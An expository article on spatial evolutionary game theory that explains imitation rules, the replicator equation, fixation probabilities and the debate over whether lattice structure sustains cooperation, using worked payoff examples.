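# Copying better-paid neighbours in spatial evolutionary games: when cooperation and fairness survive

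## The games, the copying rules and the case without neighbours

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread through a population depending on how successful they are. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in the 1970s to explain contests between animals, and economists, sociologists and physicists have since adopted it. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) describes a biological interpretation, in which successful types leave more offspring, and a cultural one, in which players copy those who do better without analysing the game.

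In a spatial evolutionary game, players sit on a lattice or at the nodes of a network. Each plays the same game with all its neighbours and adds up its payoffs. From time to time, a player compares its total with its neighbours' totals and may copy the strategy of one of them. Researchers have argued for more than thirty years about whether this copying sustains cooperative and fair strategies or eliminates them.

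A small example shows how copying better-paid neighbours can reduce cooperation. Suppose two neighbours who both cooperate earn 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 1.5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Two defectors both earn nothing. On a square lattice, everyone has four neighbours. A cooperator with two cooperating neighbours earns 2, while an adjacent defector who also has two cooperating neighbours earns 3. If the cooperator copies the defector and switches to defection, other cooperators may soon switch for the same reason.

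Elsewhere on the same lattice, a block of cooperators meets a block of defectors along a straight border. Each cooperator on the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while each defector on the border has only one and earns 1.5. A border defector that copies its higher-earning neighbour therefore becomes a cooperator, although if it switches alone, its income drops from 1.5 to 1. The copier guesses that what worked for its neighbour will also work for itself, and here that wrong guess helps cooperation.

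### The games

Most of the research uses games with two players and two strategies. The payoffs to the player named on the left are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | S |
| **Defect** | T | 0 |

Two payoffs determine the game. A cooperator gets S against a defector, and a defector gets T against a cooperator, while mutual defection pays 0 and mutual cooperation pays 1. Cooperating is risky if S is below 0, because a cooperator who meets a defector does worse than in mutual defection. A T above 1 creates a temptation to defect, since defecting against a cooperator then pays more than cooperating with it. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, vary S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2, dividing the range of values into four squares with one game in each.

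The prisoner's dilemma has both tensions (T above 1, S below 0). Police question two suspects separately, and each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both kept quiet. The snowdrift game has only the temptation (T above 1, S between 0 and 1). Two drivers are stuck at either end of a blocked road. Each would rather let the other shovel, but shovelling alone beats staying stuck, so the best reply is to do the opposite of the other player. The stag hunt has only the risk (T below 1, S below 0). Two hunters do best by hunting the stag together, but one who hunts it alone goes hungry, so the best reply is to match the other player. A game with neither tension poses no dilemma and is called the harmony game. The example above, with T = 1.5 and S = 0, lies on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game.

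Fixing two of the payoffs at 1 and 0 loses little generality. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, write the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each and halving the results gives the table above with S = −0.5 and T = 2. Whether this rescaling affects the results depends on the copying rule. On networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours (the same degree), it makes no difference under two of the five rules below, best-neighbour copying and proportional imitation. Adding a constant to all payoffs can change the results under Moran-like copying, and multiplying them all by a constant can change the results under Fermi copying.

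The mathematical work mostly uses the donation game, a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b larger than c. Mutual cooperation then gives each player b − c, a lone cooperator gets −c, a lone defector gets b, and mutual defection gives 0. *Game theory and physics* (Hauert and Szabó, 2005) divides these payoffs by b − c, which gives S = −r and T = 1 + r. The whole game is then described by one number, r = c/(b − c), the cost relative to the net benefit. The donation game is easy to calculate with because cooperating always costs c, whatever the other player does.

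Researchers study fairness with a different game, the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so a proposer who expects this offers as little as possible.

### Five ways to copy

Every rule in this section is a form of payoff-based imitation, in which players change strategy only by copying another player, with a probability that depends on payoffs. Here p is a player's payoff, q is a neighbour's payoff, and k is the degree, or number of neighbours.

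Under best-neighbour copying, also called unconditional imitation or imitate-the-best, a player adopts the strategy of its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more than it did. Otherwise it keeps its own. The rule is deterministic, and the size of the payoff difference doesn't matter.

Under proportional imitation, also called the replicator rule, a player looks at one neighbour picked at random. If the neighbour's payoff q is greater than the player's own payoff p, the player copies the neighbour with probability (q − p)/Φ; otherwise it doesn't copy. The constant Φ is the largest possible payoff difference, which keeps the probability at or below 1. Where everyone has k neighbours, Φ = k × [max(1, T) − min(0, S)].

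Fermi copying, or pairwise comparison, also starts with one random neighbour, but the player copies it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(q − p))).

The probability of copying is one half at equal payoffs. It rises smoothly towards 1 as the neighbour gets richer and falls towards 0 as the neighbour gets poorer, so players sometimes copy a worse strategy. The number β sets how strongly payoffs affect copying, and many papers quote the noise K = 1/β instead. Hauert and Szabó chose this rule over proportional imitation partly because, under proportional imitation, players never copy poorer neighbours and the copying probability has a kink at equal payoffs. These features distort the fluctuations they wanted to measure near the point where cooperators die out.

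Under Moran-like copying, a player chooses among its neighbours and itself, picking each with probability equal to that player's payoff divided by the sum of all their payoffs. Where payoffs can be negative, Roca and colleagues first add the same constant to all of them. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, describe a family of rules that ranges from this one to best-neighbour copying. These rules raise each payoff to some power before comparing them, and as the power grows, the player with the highest payoff is chosen almost every time.

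Under the death-birth rule, a player drops its strategy and copies one of its neighbours; the player itself is not a candidate. The probability of copying a given neighbour is that neighbour's fitness divided by the sum of all the neighbours' fitnesses. Fitness is computed from payoff, often as 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the intensity of selection. The name comes from the biological version, in which an individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the gap. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) defines the rule this way. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (2010) adds a social reading, in which someone reconsiders their strategy and looks only at others.

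All five rules can be applied to the cooperator from the opening example, who earns 2. Its neighbours are a cooperator earning 4, a cooperator earning 2, a defector earning 3 and a defector earning 1.5. This neighbourhood can occur on a square lattice with T = 1.5 and S = 0, which gives Φ = 6. For the death-birth rule, fitness equals payoff in this example.

| Rule | Chance of turning defector | Calculation |
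|---|---|---|
| Best-neighbour copying | 0% | the richest neighbour, with 4, cooperates |
| Proportional imitation | 4.2% | ¼ × (3 − 2)/6 |
| Fermi copying, β = 1 | 27.7% | ¼ × (0.731 + 0.378) |
| Moran-like copying | 36.0% | (3 + 1.5)/(2 + 4 + 2 + 3 + 1.5) |
| Death-birth rule | 42.9% | (3 + 1.5)/(4 + 2 + 3 + 1.5) |

With the same information, the same player has no chance of switching to defection under one rule and a roughly even chance under another. The ranking of the rules can also change. Suppose that two players further out defect, so that the rich cooperator's payoff falls from 4 to 2. The richest neighbour is now the defector with 3, so the player's chance of switching under best-neighbour copying rises from 0% to 100%. Under proportional imitation it stays at 4.2%, because the only comparison that could turn this player into a defector has not changed.

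Some of the differences in the table are only differences in speed. Proportional imitation is slow because Φ is large, but a slow rule applied often enough can take a population just as far as a fast one. In the long run, what matters is which neighbours a player considers, whether it ever copies a poorer one, and how much its own payoff counts. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) puts these differences into a single formula with two parameters, the number of neighbours a player considers and the weight it gives to its own fitness. If a player considers all its neighbours and gives its own fitness no weight, the formula is the death-birth rule. If it instead gives itself the same weight as each neighbour, the result is Moran-like copying. If it considers only one neighbour and weighs the two of them equally, the result is Fermi copying,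 provided that fitness is an exponential function of payoff.

Weak selection is the limiting case in which payoffs only slightly alter the chance of being copied, which makes the differences in any single step small. With w = 0.01, the death-birth figure in the table rises from 42.9% to 49.8%, almost exactly the share of defectors among the neighbours. Most mathematical results in this field concern this limit.

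Studies that use the same game, lattice and copying rule can still differ in timing. In some models all players update at once, and in others they update one at a time.

### Why copy in proportion to the difference?

Most of these rules entered the field because they were simple or already used in biology, but proportional imitation has a stronger justification. Schlag (1996) asked which rule a learner with very little information should choose, in the working paper *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, which was published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1998.

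Schlag's learner chooses repeatedly among actions with uncertain payoffs. After each round it sees what one other individual did and earned, and it remembers nothing from earlier rounds. It doesn't know how the payoffs are distributed, and it wants a rule under which its expected payoff never falls from one round to the next, whatever those distributions are.

If players copy anyone who did better, the population can drift to the action with the lower average payoff, because the rule ignores how much better the other player did. Suppose one action always pays 4, and another pays 10 with probability 0.45 and 0 otherwise. The gamble is better on average, paying 4.5. But a safe player who looks at a gambler sees a higher payoff only 45% of the time, while a gambler who looks at a safe player sees a higher payoff 55% of the time. More players therefore leave the gamble than join it, and the population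 drifts to the safe action.

Proportional imitation fixes this. With a largest possible payoff difference of 10, the safe player switches with probability 0.45 × 6/10 = 0.27, and the gambler with probability 0.55 × 4/10 = 0.22. The net flow towards the gamble is 0.05, which equals the difference in average payoffs divided by 10. Schlag proved that a rule meets the learner's demand only if it changes actions by imitation alone and the difference between the two switching probabilities is proportional to the difference between the two payoffs. Among the rules that meet this demand and raise expected payoffs fastest, proportional imitation is the only one under which a player never copies a poorer player.

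Schlag's proof assumes, in its basic setting, that an action has the same payoff distribution for everyone who uses it, so another player's income is reliable evidence of what you would earn. This assumption fails on a lattice, because your neighbour has different neighbours from yours. The defector on the border in the opening example saw a cooperator earning 3, copied it, and got 1. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) makes the point more generally for Moran processes and Fermi copying, where a player who adopts a higher earner's strategy may end up with less if players differ. Schlag's argument is therefore a good reason to copy in proportion in a population without neighbours, but a much weaker one in the spatial games to which researchers later applied the rule. That weakness may help cooperation, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma who worked out its own best reply would never switch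 to cooperation.

### A large population without neighbours

To judge what neighbours contribute, one needs to know what happens without them. In a well-mixed population everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Let x be the share of cooperators. The average payoffs of cooperators and defectors are then

πC = x + S(1 − x) and πD = Tx.

Let the players use proportional imitation, and pick one player and one role model at random. With probability x(1 − x) the player is a cooperator looking at a defector, and with the same probability it is a defector looking at a cooperator. If defectors earn more, only the first kind of meeting changes anything, and it removes a cooperator with probability (πD − πC)/Φ. If cooperators earn more, only the second kind matters, and it adds a cooperator with probability (πC − πD)/Φ. Either way, the expected change has the same form. In a very large population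 random fluctuations average out, and after a change in the unit of time that absorbs Φ the result is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(πC − πD).

This is the replicator equation for two strategies, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, starting from biology. Since the average payoff in the population is xπC + (1 − x)πD, the right-hand side equals x times the amount by which the cooperators' payoff exceeds that average. A strategy's share grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less.

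The derivation assumed that players compare average payoffs. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, shows that the replicator equation also follows if players compare their payoffs from a single game, which depend partly on luck. This is because the average of the payoff differences equals the difference of the averages. The argument works only if the copying probability is a linear function of the payoff difference. Fermi copying is nonlinear, so with single-game payoffs it does not lead to the replicator equation.

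The equation's predictions follow from the sign of πC − πD, which works out as S(1 − x) − (T − 1)x.

In the prisoner's dilemma, S is negative and T − 1 is positive, so the expression is negative at every x. The share of cooperators falls from any starting point until everyone defects. The same happens in the opening example, where S is 0, because without the lattice the temptation alone is enough to eliminate cooperation. In the donation game, the difference is −c.

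In the snowdrift game both S and T − 1 are positive. When cooperators are rare the first term dominates and they gain; when they are common the second dominates and they lose. The two balance at

x = S/(S + T − 1),

and the population settles there from any mixed start. With T = 1.6 and S = 0.4, cooperators end up with 40%. No neighbours are needed to keep cooperation going in this game, so a spatial version has to beat that figure before anyone can credit the lattice with helping.

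In the stag hunt both signs flip, and the same formula now gives a tipping point. With T = 0.8 and S = −0.6, it is 75% cooperators. A population that starts with 80% cooperators ends in full cooperation, and one that starts with 70% ends in full defection, even though everyone would earn more if all cooperated.

Some other rules lead to the same outcomes as proportional imitation. If players compare average payoffs, Fermi copying moves the population in the same direction at a different speed, so it stops at the same places. The Moran process, which the next part describes, leads to what *Coevolutionary Dynamics* (2005) calls the adjusted replicator equation. This equation divides the payoff difference by the average fitness, which changes only the speed when there are two strategies. Best-neighbour copying is the exception, because in a well-mixed population all cooperators earn practically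 the same, and so do all defectors. If everyone updates at once, they all adopt whichever strategy earns more, and the snowdrift mix disappears in a single round.

### Finite populations and the role of luck

The replicator equation leaves out chance. Real and simulated populations are finite, so a bad strategy can spread by luck and a good one can die out. The standard model of this is the Moran process, which comes from population genetics. In each step, one of the population's N members reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces a member picked at random. In social terms, someone gives up one strategy and adopts another, and the strategies of successful players are more likely to spread.

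Neither the Moran process nor any of the copying rules can bring back a strategy that nobody uses any more, so nothing changes once all players cooperate or all defect. The natural quantity to calculate is therefore the fixation probability, which is the chance that a new strategy spreads from one player to the whole population.

Traulsen and Hauert derive it step by step. Suppose there are j cooperators, and let γj be the chance that the next step removes one, divided by the chance that it adds one. The fixation probability of a single cooperator is then

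ρC = 1 / (1 + γ1 + γ1γ2 + … + γ1γ2⋯γN−1).

If payoffs have no influence, every γ equals 1, the denominator is a sum of N ones, and ρC = 1/N. This also follows from the fact that, without selection, the descendants of one of the N original members eventually fill the whole population, and each member is equally likely to be that one. Much of the mathematical work uses this neutral value as a benchmark. Selection favours a strategy if its fixation probability is greater than 1/N.

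In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 in a well-mixed population of 100, a cooperator earns less than a defector by c + b/(N − 1), or about 1.03. The second term arises because a cooperator never receives its own gift. Traulsen and Hauert's formulas for Fermi copying hold at any intensity of selection. At an intensity of 0.01, they give a lone cooperator a fixation probability of about 0.57%, compared with 1% under neutral drift, and a lone defector among cooperators about 1.6%. Selection therefore works against cooperation, but a lone cooperator can still take over. In a population of 10,000 at the same intensity, its chance of doing so falls below 10⁻⁴⁵, so the replicator equation's prediction that cooperators vanish is almost exact.

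*Replicator dynamics as the large population limit of a discrete Moran process* (2025) proves a connection between the two descriptions when selection is weak.

### Three things "cooperation survives" can mean

Papers that report the survival of cooperation often measure different things.

Most simulations measure a lasting share. Hauert and Szabó, for example, start their lattices of 160,000 to a million players from a random arrangement, wait until the share of cooperators stops drifting, and then average it over 10,000 to a million rounds. No mix lasts for ever, because every finite population that changes only by copying eventually reaches a uniform state and stays there. But in games where the replicator equation predicts a stable mix, the time this takes grows exponentially with population size. For a large population, a lasting share therefore means one that persists for as long as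 anyone could observe it.

Mathematical work usually compares fixation probabilities. Wang and colleagues count cooperators as favoured when ρC is greater than ρD, meaning one cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than one defector is to take over a population of cooperators. If mistakes introduce new strategies only rarely, the population then spends more time in full cooperation than in full defection. Favoured cooperators can still fail nearly every time. In a population of 100, a cooperator with a fixation probability of 1.1% may well count as favoured, but its strategy dies out 989 times in 1,000.

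Other papers instead test whether ρC exceeds 1/N. For the rules and games that Wang and colleagues study, the two tests agree under weak selection. In a stag hunt they can disagree. Traulsen and Hauert show that if the tipping point lies between one third and one half, a large population under weak selection has ρC above ρD while both are below 1/N. Each strategy then resists invasion by the other, and ρC exceeds ρD only because cooperation resists better. *The limits of weak selection and large population size* (2016) shows that the condition for ρC to exceed 1/N also depends on whether selection becomes weak first or the population becomes large first.

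The most demanding meaning is complete takeover, in which everyone ends up cooperating. In a stag hunt, whether this happens depends on the starting share of cooperators, so a report of takeover means little unless it also gives that share.

The three measures can give different results for the same game. In a snowdrift game with T = 1.6 and S = 0.4, cooperators in a large well-mixed population keep a lasting share of 40%, so they survive by the first measure. But they never take over in any realistic time. Under weak selection, ρC is also smaller than ρD, because ρC is larger only when 1 + S is greater than T, and here 1 + S is 1.4.

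## Simulations in which everyone copies the best-paid neighbour

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran an early simulation for his 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Players on a square lattice played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours, and then any player with a more successful neighbour adopted the strategy of the most successful one. At the start, one player always defected and all the others used Tit for Tat, a strategy that cooperates at the first encounter and then copies the other player's last move. *Games on Grids* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1999) describes how defection spread from that one player in snowflake patterns around islands of Tit for Tat players. The chance of a further encounter was one third, so a pair met 1.5 times on average. Nowak and Sigmund remark that one could have guessed from these islands that cooperation might persist on a lattice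 even without repetition.

Martin Nowak and Robert May showed in *Nature* in 1992 that spatial structure can keep cooperation alive. *The Evolution of Cooperation in a Lattice-Structured Population* (1997) explains that they simplified Axelrod's model to isolate the effect of space. They replaced Tit for Tat with plain cooperation and had each pair play only once per round, so nobody could retaliate. Each player had eight neighbours, on the squares a chess king can reach in one move, and all players updated at the same time by best-neighbour copying. Nowak and May set S to 0 and varied T. With S at 0, cooperators in a well-mixed population die out whenever T is above 1.

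Cooperators survived on the lattice. For T between 1.8 and 2, their share settled at about 32% from almost any starting arrangement, while clusters of cooperators and defectors kept growing, colliding and breaking up. *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a chapter of the textbook *Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics* by Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), includes a short program that reproduces this result with T = 1.85, starting from 90% cooperators.

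### Borders, corners and the inside of a cluster

In those runs each player also played a game with itself. This makes some sense if a site on the lattice stands for a whole group that shares a strategy, and much less if it stands for one individual. Nowak and Sigmund say the main results don't depend on this detail. It does move the thresholds, though, because a cooperator earns an extra 1 from playing itself and a defector earns nothing extra. Nowak (2006), in the chapter *Spatial Games* of *Evolutionary Dynamics*, leaves self-play out, and so does the arithmetic below unless noted otherwise.

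Suppose cooperators fill the left half of the lattice and defectors the right half. A cooperator on the border has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5. A defector on the border has three and earns 3T. If T is below 5/3, 3T is less than 5, so every border defector's best-paid neighbour is a cooperator. All the border defectors then switch at once, and cooperation advances by one column per round.

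Above T = 5/3, the border stops advancing but doesn't retreat. A border cooperator earns less than the defectors it faces, but it can also see the cooperators behind it, who have eight cooperating neighbours and earn 8. It copies them, and so keeps cooperating, until 3T exceeds 8. This requires T to be above 8/3, far outside the usual range. A cluster therefore protects its members because they earn most of their income from each other and because those on the edge copy richer cooperators further in.

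The second kind of protection requires a cluster large enough to contain a player surrounded entirely by cooperators. A lone cooperator earns nothing and disappears in the next round. In a 2×2 block, each cooperator earns 3, while the best-placed defectors outside have two cooperating neighbours and earn 2T. The block grows if T is below 3/2 and vanishes if T is above it. In a 3×3 block, the central player earns 8 and is a neighbour of every other member. This block grows if T is below 5/3 and, as Nowak shows, stays the same size if T is between 5/3 and 8/3.

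Defectors, by contrast, reduce their own payoffs as they spread, because their neighbours become defectors too. A lone defector in a field of cooperators earns 8T, more than anyone nearby, so all eight neighbours copy it, which creates a 3×3 block of defectors. The player at the centre then earns nothing, the four in the middle of the sides earn 3T, and the four at the corners earn 5T. What happens next depends on the corners. The cooperator diagonally outside each corner touches only one defector and earns 7, and cooperators one step further out earn 8.

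If T is below 7/5, the corner defectors earn 5T, which is less than 7, and they turn back into cooperators. The sides turn back in the same round if T is below 6/5, and one round later if T is between 6/5 and 7/5. Only the original defector remains, and the cycle starts again. If T is between 7/5 and 8/5, the block doesn't change. The corner defectors earn more than the cooperators next to them, so they keep defecting, but those cooperators keep cooperating because they also have neighbours earning 8. If T is above 8/5, 5T is more than 8, so every cooperator that touches a corner switches and the 3×3 block becomes a 5×5 block.

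Roca and colleagues found that the level of cooperation in their simulations at exactly T = 1.4 differs from the levels at 1.3999 and 1.4001. This happens because at 1.4 the corner defector and the cooperator opposite it both earn 7.

Self-play adds 1 to each cooperator's total and changes the thresholds as follows.

| What happens | Condition without self-play | T without self-play | T with self-play |
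|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators advance across a straight border | 3T < 5 | below 5/3 | below 2 |
| A 3×3 block of defectors shrinks at its corners | 5T < 7 | below 7/5 | below 8/5 |
| A 3×3 block of defectors grows from its corners | 5T > 8 | above 8/5 | above 9/5 |

As the last column shows, Nowak and May's range of 1.8 to 2 is where both cooperators and defectors can advance. Without self-play, it shrinks to between 8/5 and 5/3.

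When T = 1.65, which lies in that strip, a 5×5 block of defectors spreads at its corners but retreats in the middle of its sides. A corner defector earns 8.25, more than the 8 earned by the richest cooperators. A defector in the middle of a side earns only 4.95, while the cooperator opposite earns 5. Defectors therefore gain ground where the border bends around them and lose it where the border is straight. These changes also alter the border's shape. When cooperators push into the middle of a side, they create new corners of defectors on either side of the gap, so the border never settles into a fixed line.

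Nowak ran this version of the model on a 100×100 lattice whose opposite edges are joined. At T = 1.10 most players cooperate, with a few motionless lines of defectors and some single defectors that repeatedly grow to nine squares and shrink back to one. At 1.35 the lines have joined into a network whose width pulsates between one and three squares. At 1.55 the network is irregular and static, and cooperators are still the majority. At 1.65 defectors hold most of the lattice, and the cooperators live in clusters that constantly move, but their share stays very close to 30%. At 1.70 the pattern is static again, with a few clusters of cooperators among defectors.

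The 30% figure applies only between 8/5 and 5/3, where both sides advance and most starting arrangements lead to the same mix. Outside that range, the final share depends strongly on the start, so a single percentage means little unless the starting arrangement is also given.

When T is in the strip, a single defector in the middle of a field of cooperators produces a growing pattern that resembles a Persian carpet and changes every round. The pattern stays symmetrical because the starting arrangement is symmetrical and the rules treat every direction alike. Nowak also describes "walkers", groups of ten cooperators that travel through a field of defectors when T is between 3/2 and 5/3. One walker changes little, but a collision between two can make cooperation spread rapidly. Because the lattice has a finite number of arrangements and the rule is deterministic, every run must end in a fixed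 pattern or a repeating cycle, though Nowak notes that this can take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

In these models, a strategy can also spread while earning less on average than its rival. In a 5×5 block of defectors at T = 1.70, the four corners earn 8.5 each, the twelve other players along the sides earn 5.1 each, and the nine inside earn nothing, for an average of 3.8. The cooperators around the block earn nearly 8 on average. The defectors still spread because players copy their best-paid neighbour, so the outcome depends on who earns most where the two strategies meet. *More Spatial Games* (1994) states the general result that the strategy with the higher average payoff can decline steadily towards extinction.

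### Beyond one game and one lattice

Cooperation spreads more easily in Nowak and May's game than in a proper prisoner's dilemma, because a cooperator who meets a defector earns no less than it would under mutual defection. In a proper prisoner's dilemma, S is negative. A border cooperator earns 5 + 3S, so cooperators advance only while T − S is below 5/3. *2×2 games* (Hauert, 2003) gives the same line as the rough limit for the survival of clusters. Roca and colleagues found it to be the most important boundary between cooperation and defection in their simulations of best-neighbour copying with eight neighbours.

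In the donation game the condition becomes b > 4c, where b is the benefit of a donation and c is its cost. A border cooperator receives five donations and makes eight, so it earns 5b − 8c, while a border defector receives three and makes none, so it earns 3b. The condition T − S < 5/3 holds in two ninths of the prisoner's dilemmas in the square that Roca and colleagues study. Best-neighbour copying can therefore sustain cooperation in real prisoner's dilemmas, but only in the milder ones.

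Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein (2002), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, analysed the local payoffs on a lattice with four neighbours, without assuming that any two of the payoffs are equal. They found five regimes. Defectors take over completely in one, and the two strategies coexist in the others, with cooperators either a majority that holds large areas or a minority in small clusters, which may be moving or fixed. One of their runs, on a 40×40 lattice with payoffs equivalent to T = 1.2 and S = −0.2, starts with half the players cooperating. Cooperation collapses to a few small islands within the first rounds, and these then grow until cooperators are the majority. The early collapse is typical of a random start, in which most cooperators have too many defecting neighbours and only the luckily placed ones survive to be copied.

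The patterns also depend on the shape of the lattice. With four neighbours and S = 0, Nowak finds that the patterns keep changing when T is between 4/3 and 3/2. Between 3/2 and 2, clusters of cooperators still extend horizontally and vertically, in a pattern like a railway network. On a hexagonal lattice, where everyone has six neighbours, cooperators and defectors again coexist for some values of T, but the patterns are mostly static. The same is true when players sit at random points and count everyone within a certain distance as a neighbour.

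### The dispute over timing

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected to the assumption that all players update their strategies at the same time. Seasons may synchronise some biological processes, but in most social settings people reconsider their choices at different times. They argued that simulations of such settings should update one randomly chosen player at a time.

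Huberman and Glance repeated one of Nowak and May's experiments with both simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating. A single defector started at the centre of a 99×99 lattice of cooperators, and players also played themselves. Simultaneous updating produced the familiar symmetrical carpet pattern, but with one-at-a-time updating everybody was defecting within about a hundred generations, where a generation is the time in which each player updates once on average. Huberman and Glance reported the same outcome whenever the initial arrangement contained at least one defector, and they concluded that the earlier results on territory and cooperation were in doubt.

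Timing can matter so much here because a defector that switches alone may switch back. In the version without self-play, with T = 1.65 and a long straight border, a defector on the border earns 4.95 and copies a neighbouring cooperator that earns 5. If the whole column switches with it, the border moves by one column. If it switches alone, it has only three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The defectors on either side of it now touch four cooperators instead of three and earn 6.6, while the cooperators behind it earn 6. At its next update, its best-paid neighbour is a defector, so it switches back.

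The cooperators' advance along straight borders, which was all that offset their losses at corners, therefore depends on everyone updating at the same time. Random timing makes borders ragged, and on a ragged border some defectors touch five cooperators, earn 8.25 and convert all of them. The same reasoning applies with self-play throughout the range from 1.8 to 2. Nowak briefly makes the general point that random timing disrupts straight borders and that irregular borders favour defectors.

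The damage should therefore be smaller at lower values of T. Below 3/2, the defectors next to a lone convert earn less than 6, so the convert stays and its neighbours follow. Nowak shows a 3×3 block of cooperators invading a field of defectors with one-at-a-time updating even at T = 1.59, just below where a defector with five cooperating neighbours outearns every cooperator. Because the block's sides are so short, the defectors next to a new convert touch only three cooperators, so they switch as well.

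Huberman and Glance also found that cooperation survived one-at-a-time updating if players compared scores from some time ago, and that longer delays produced more cooperation. They didn't think this justified the original model, because delayed information can produce complicated behaviour that simultaneous updating doesn't capture. But people who copy a successful neighbour are often responding to results that are months old, so one-at-a-time updating with instant information is an idealisation too.

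Nowak and May, joined by Sebastian Bonhoeffer, replied in 1994. Whereas Huberman and Glance had tested a single value of T, they covered more values, copying rules with an element of chance, and other arrangements of players, including random ones. They defended the claim that spatial structure generally helps cooperators survive. *More Spatial Games*, also published in 1994, similarly compares deterministic with random rules and discrete with continuous time.

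A later set of runs shows how both sides could point to simulations that supported them. *Robustness and fragility*, the next chapter of Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm's textbook, starts from the standard case of T = 1.85 with self-play and 32% cooperators and changes one assumption at a time. Updating players one by one eliminates cooperation, as Huberman and Glance had found. Cooperation disappears even if only about 15% of players fail to update with the rest, a result the chapter credits to Mukherji and colleagues (1996). Dropping self-play also prevents cooperation from emerging, since 1.85 is then well above 5/3. So does raising the payoff for mutual defection from 0 to 0.1. A border defector, who plays three cooperators, five defectors and itself, then earns 5.55 + 0.6 = 6.15, just above the 6 earned by the cooperator it faces, so the cooperators can no longer advance. Occasional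 random choices of strategy also reduce cooperation sharply.

At T = 1.3, cooperation survives even when the chapter makes all the changes together, including a 5% chance of choosing at random. More than half the players cooperate in the long run, although only 25% do at the start. A border defector earns 4.4 against the cooperator's 5, and if one defector switches alone, its defecting neighbours earn 5.6 while the cooperators behind it earn 6. Cooperators therefore have a margin at every step, whereas at T = 1.85, in the famous example, the margin was so thin that almost any change, not just one in timing, removed it.

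The size of the sensitive region across games remained an open question. In *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, Hauert (2002) surveyed the whole range of games and reported that space promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma for a small but important range of payoffs. Hauert also judged the survey's conclusions to be almost independent of how the lattice updates. Roca and colleagues object that the runs lasted only 48 rounds on a 51×51 lattice, when populations of that size need well over 1,000 rounds to settle.

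Roca and colleagues ran a much longer check. They simulated 10,000 players with eight neighbours each, half of them cooperators at the start, in 1,681 games spaced evenly across the range of S and T. Each game got 100 runs of 10,000 rounds, and the version in which players updated one at a time had the same total number of updates. Under proportional imitation, timing made almost no difference to the final level of cooperation or the path towards it. Under Moran-like copying there were some differences. Under best-neighbour copying, the results were similar over most of the range, and the only important change was in snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3. Roca and colleagues place Huberman and Glance's game in this region.

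That match is less close than it appears, because Huberman and Glance included self-play and Roca and colleagues did not. Without self-play, a game with S = 0 and T = 1.85 no longer produces the advancing borders that the original example relied on, under either kind of timing. The broader finding doesn't depend on that match, because it comes from comparing the two kinds of timing game by game within one model.

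Huberman and Glance were therefore right about their example but wrong to generalise from it. The symmetrical carpets and the steady 32% cooperation at T = 1.85 both need simultaneous updating, so 32% cannot be a general constant of cooperation on lattices. But the runs at T = 1.3 show that one defector does not always destroy cooperation when players update one at a time. Simultaneous updating does not always favour cooperators either. Roca and colleagues cite studies of the snowdrift game in which one-at-a-time updating raised cooperation for some payoffs and lowered it for others.

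## Simulations in which copying is subject to error

Under best-neighbour copying, tiny changes to a model can remove cooperation, and the final share of cooperators often depends on the starting arrangement. Physicists who wanted to measure exactly when cooperators die out turned to Fermi copying, with one player updating at a time. Szabó and Fáth report that under these rules a lattice ends up in full cooperation, full defection or a mix that doesn't depend on the starting arrangement.

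The formula resembles the standard rule for simulating magnets, in which atoms flip direction at random but are more likely to flip when doing so lowers the energy. Hauert and Szabó point out that a flip which lowers an atom's local energy also lowers the total, whereas a player who copies a richer neighbour may make the population poorer. Another difference is that players can adopt only their neighbours' strategies, so all changes happen on the borders between cooperators and defectors.

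The noise K sets how large a payoff difference must be to matter. With K = 0.1, a player copies a neighbour who earned 0.1 more with probability 73%, and one who earned 0.1 less with probability 27%. If the neighbour earned a whole unit less, the probability is below 0.005%. As K approaches 0, players always copy a neighbour who earned more and never one who earned less. *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) finds that, in simulations on networks, the low-noise results closely resemble those of proportional imitation.

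At the other extreme, as K grows without limit, the player copies the neighbour with probability one half, whatever the payoffs. High noise is the same as weak selection, and mathematicians have proved that this rule never favours cooperation under weak selection. At intermediate values of K, the noise can represent misjudged payoffs, fluctuating payoffs or plain mistakes.

### How cooperators die out

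In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, Szabó and Tőke (1998) used lattices of 40,000 to a million players. Each player played four neighbours and itself, S was 0, and the temptation T varied. At K = 0.5, everyone ended up cooperating when T was below 1.2687 and defecting when it was above 1.6644. Between these values the two strategies coexisted, and cooperators became rarer as T rose. At K = 0.1, cooperators survived until T = 1.8472.

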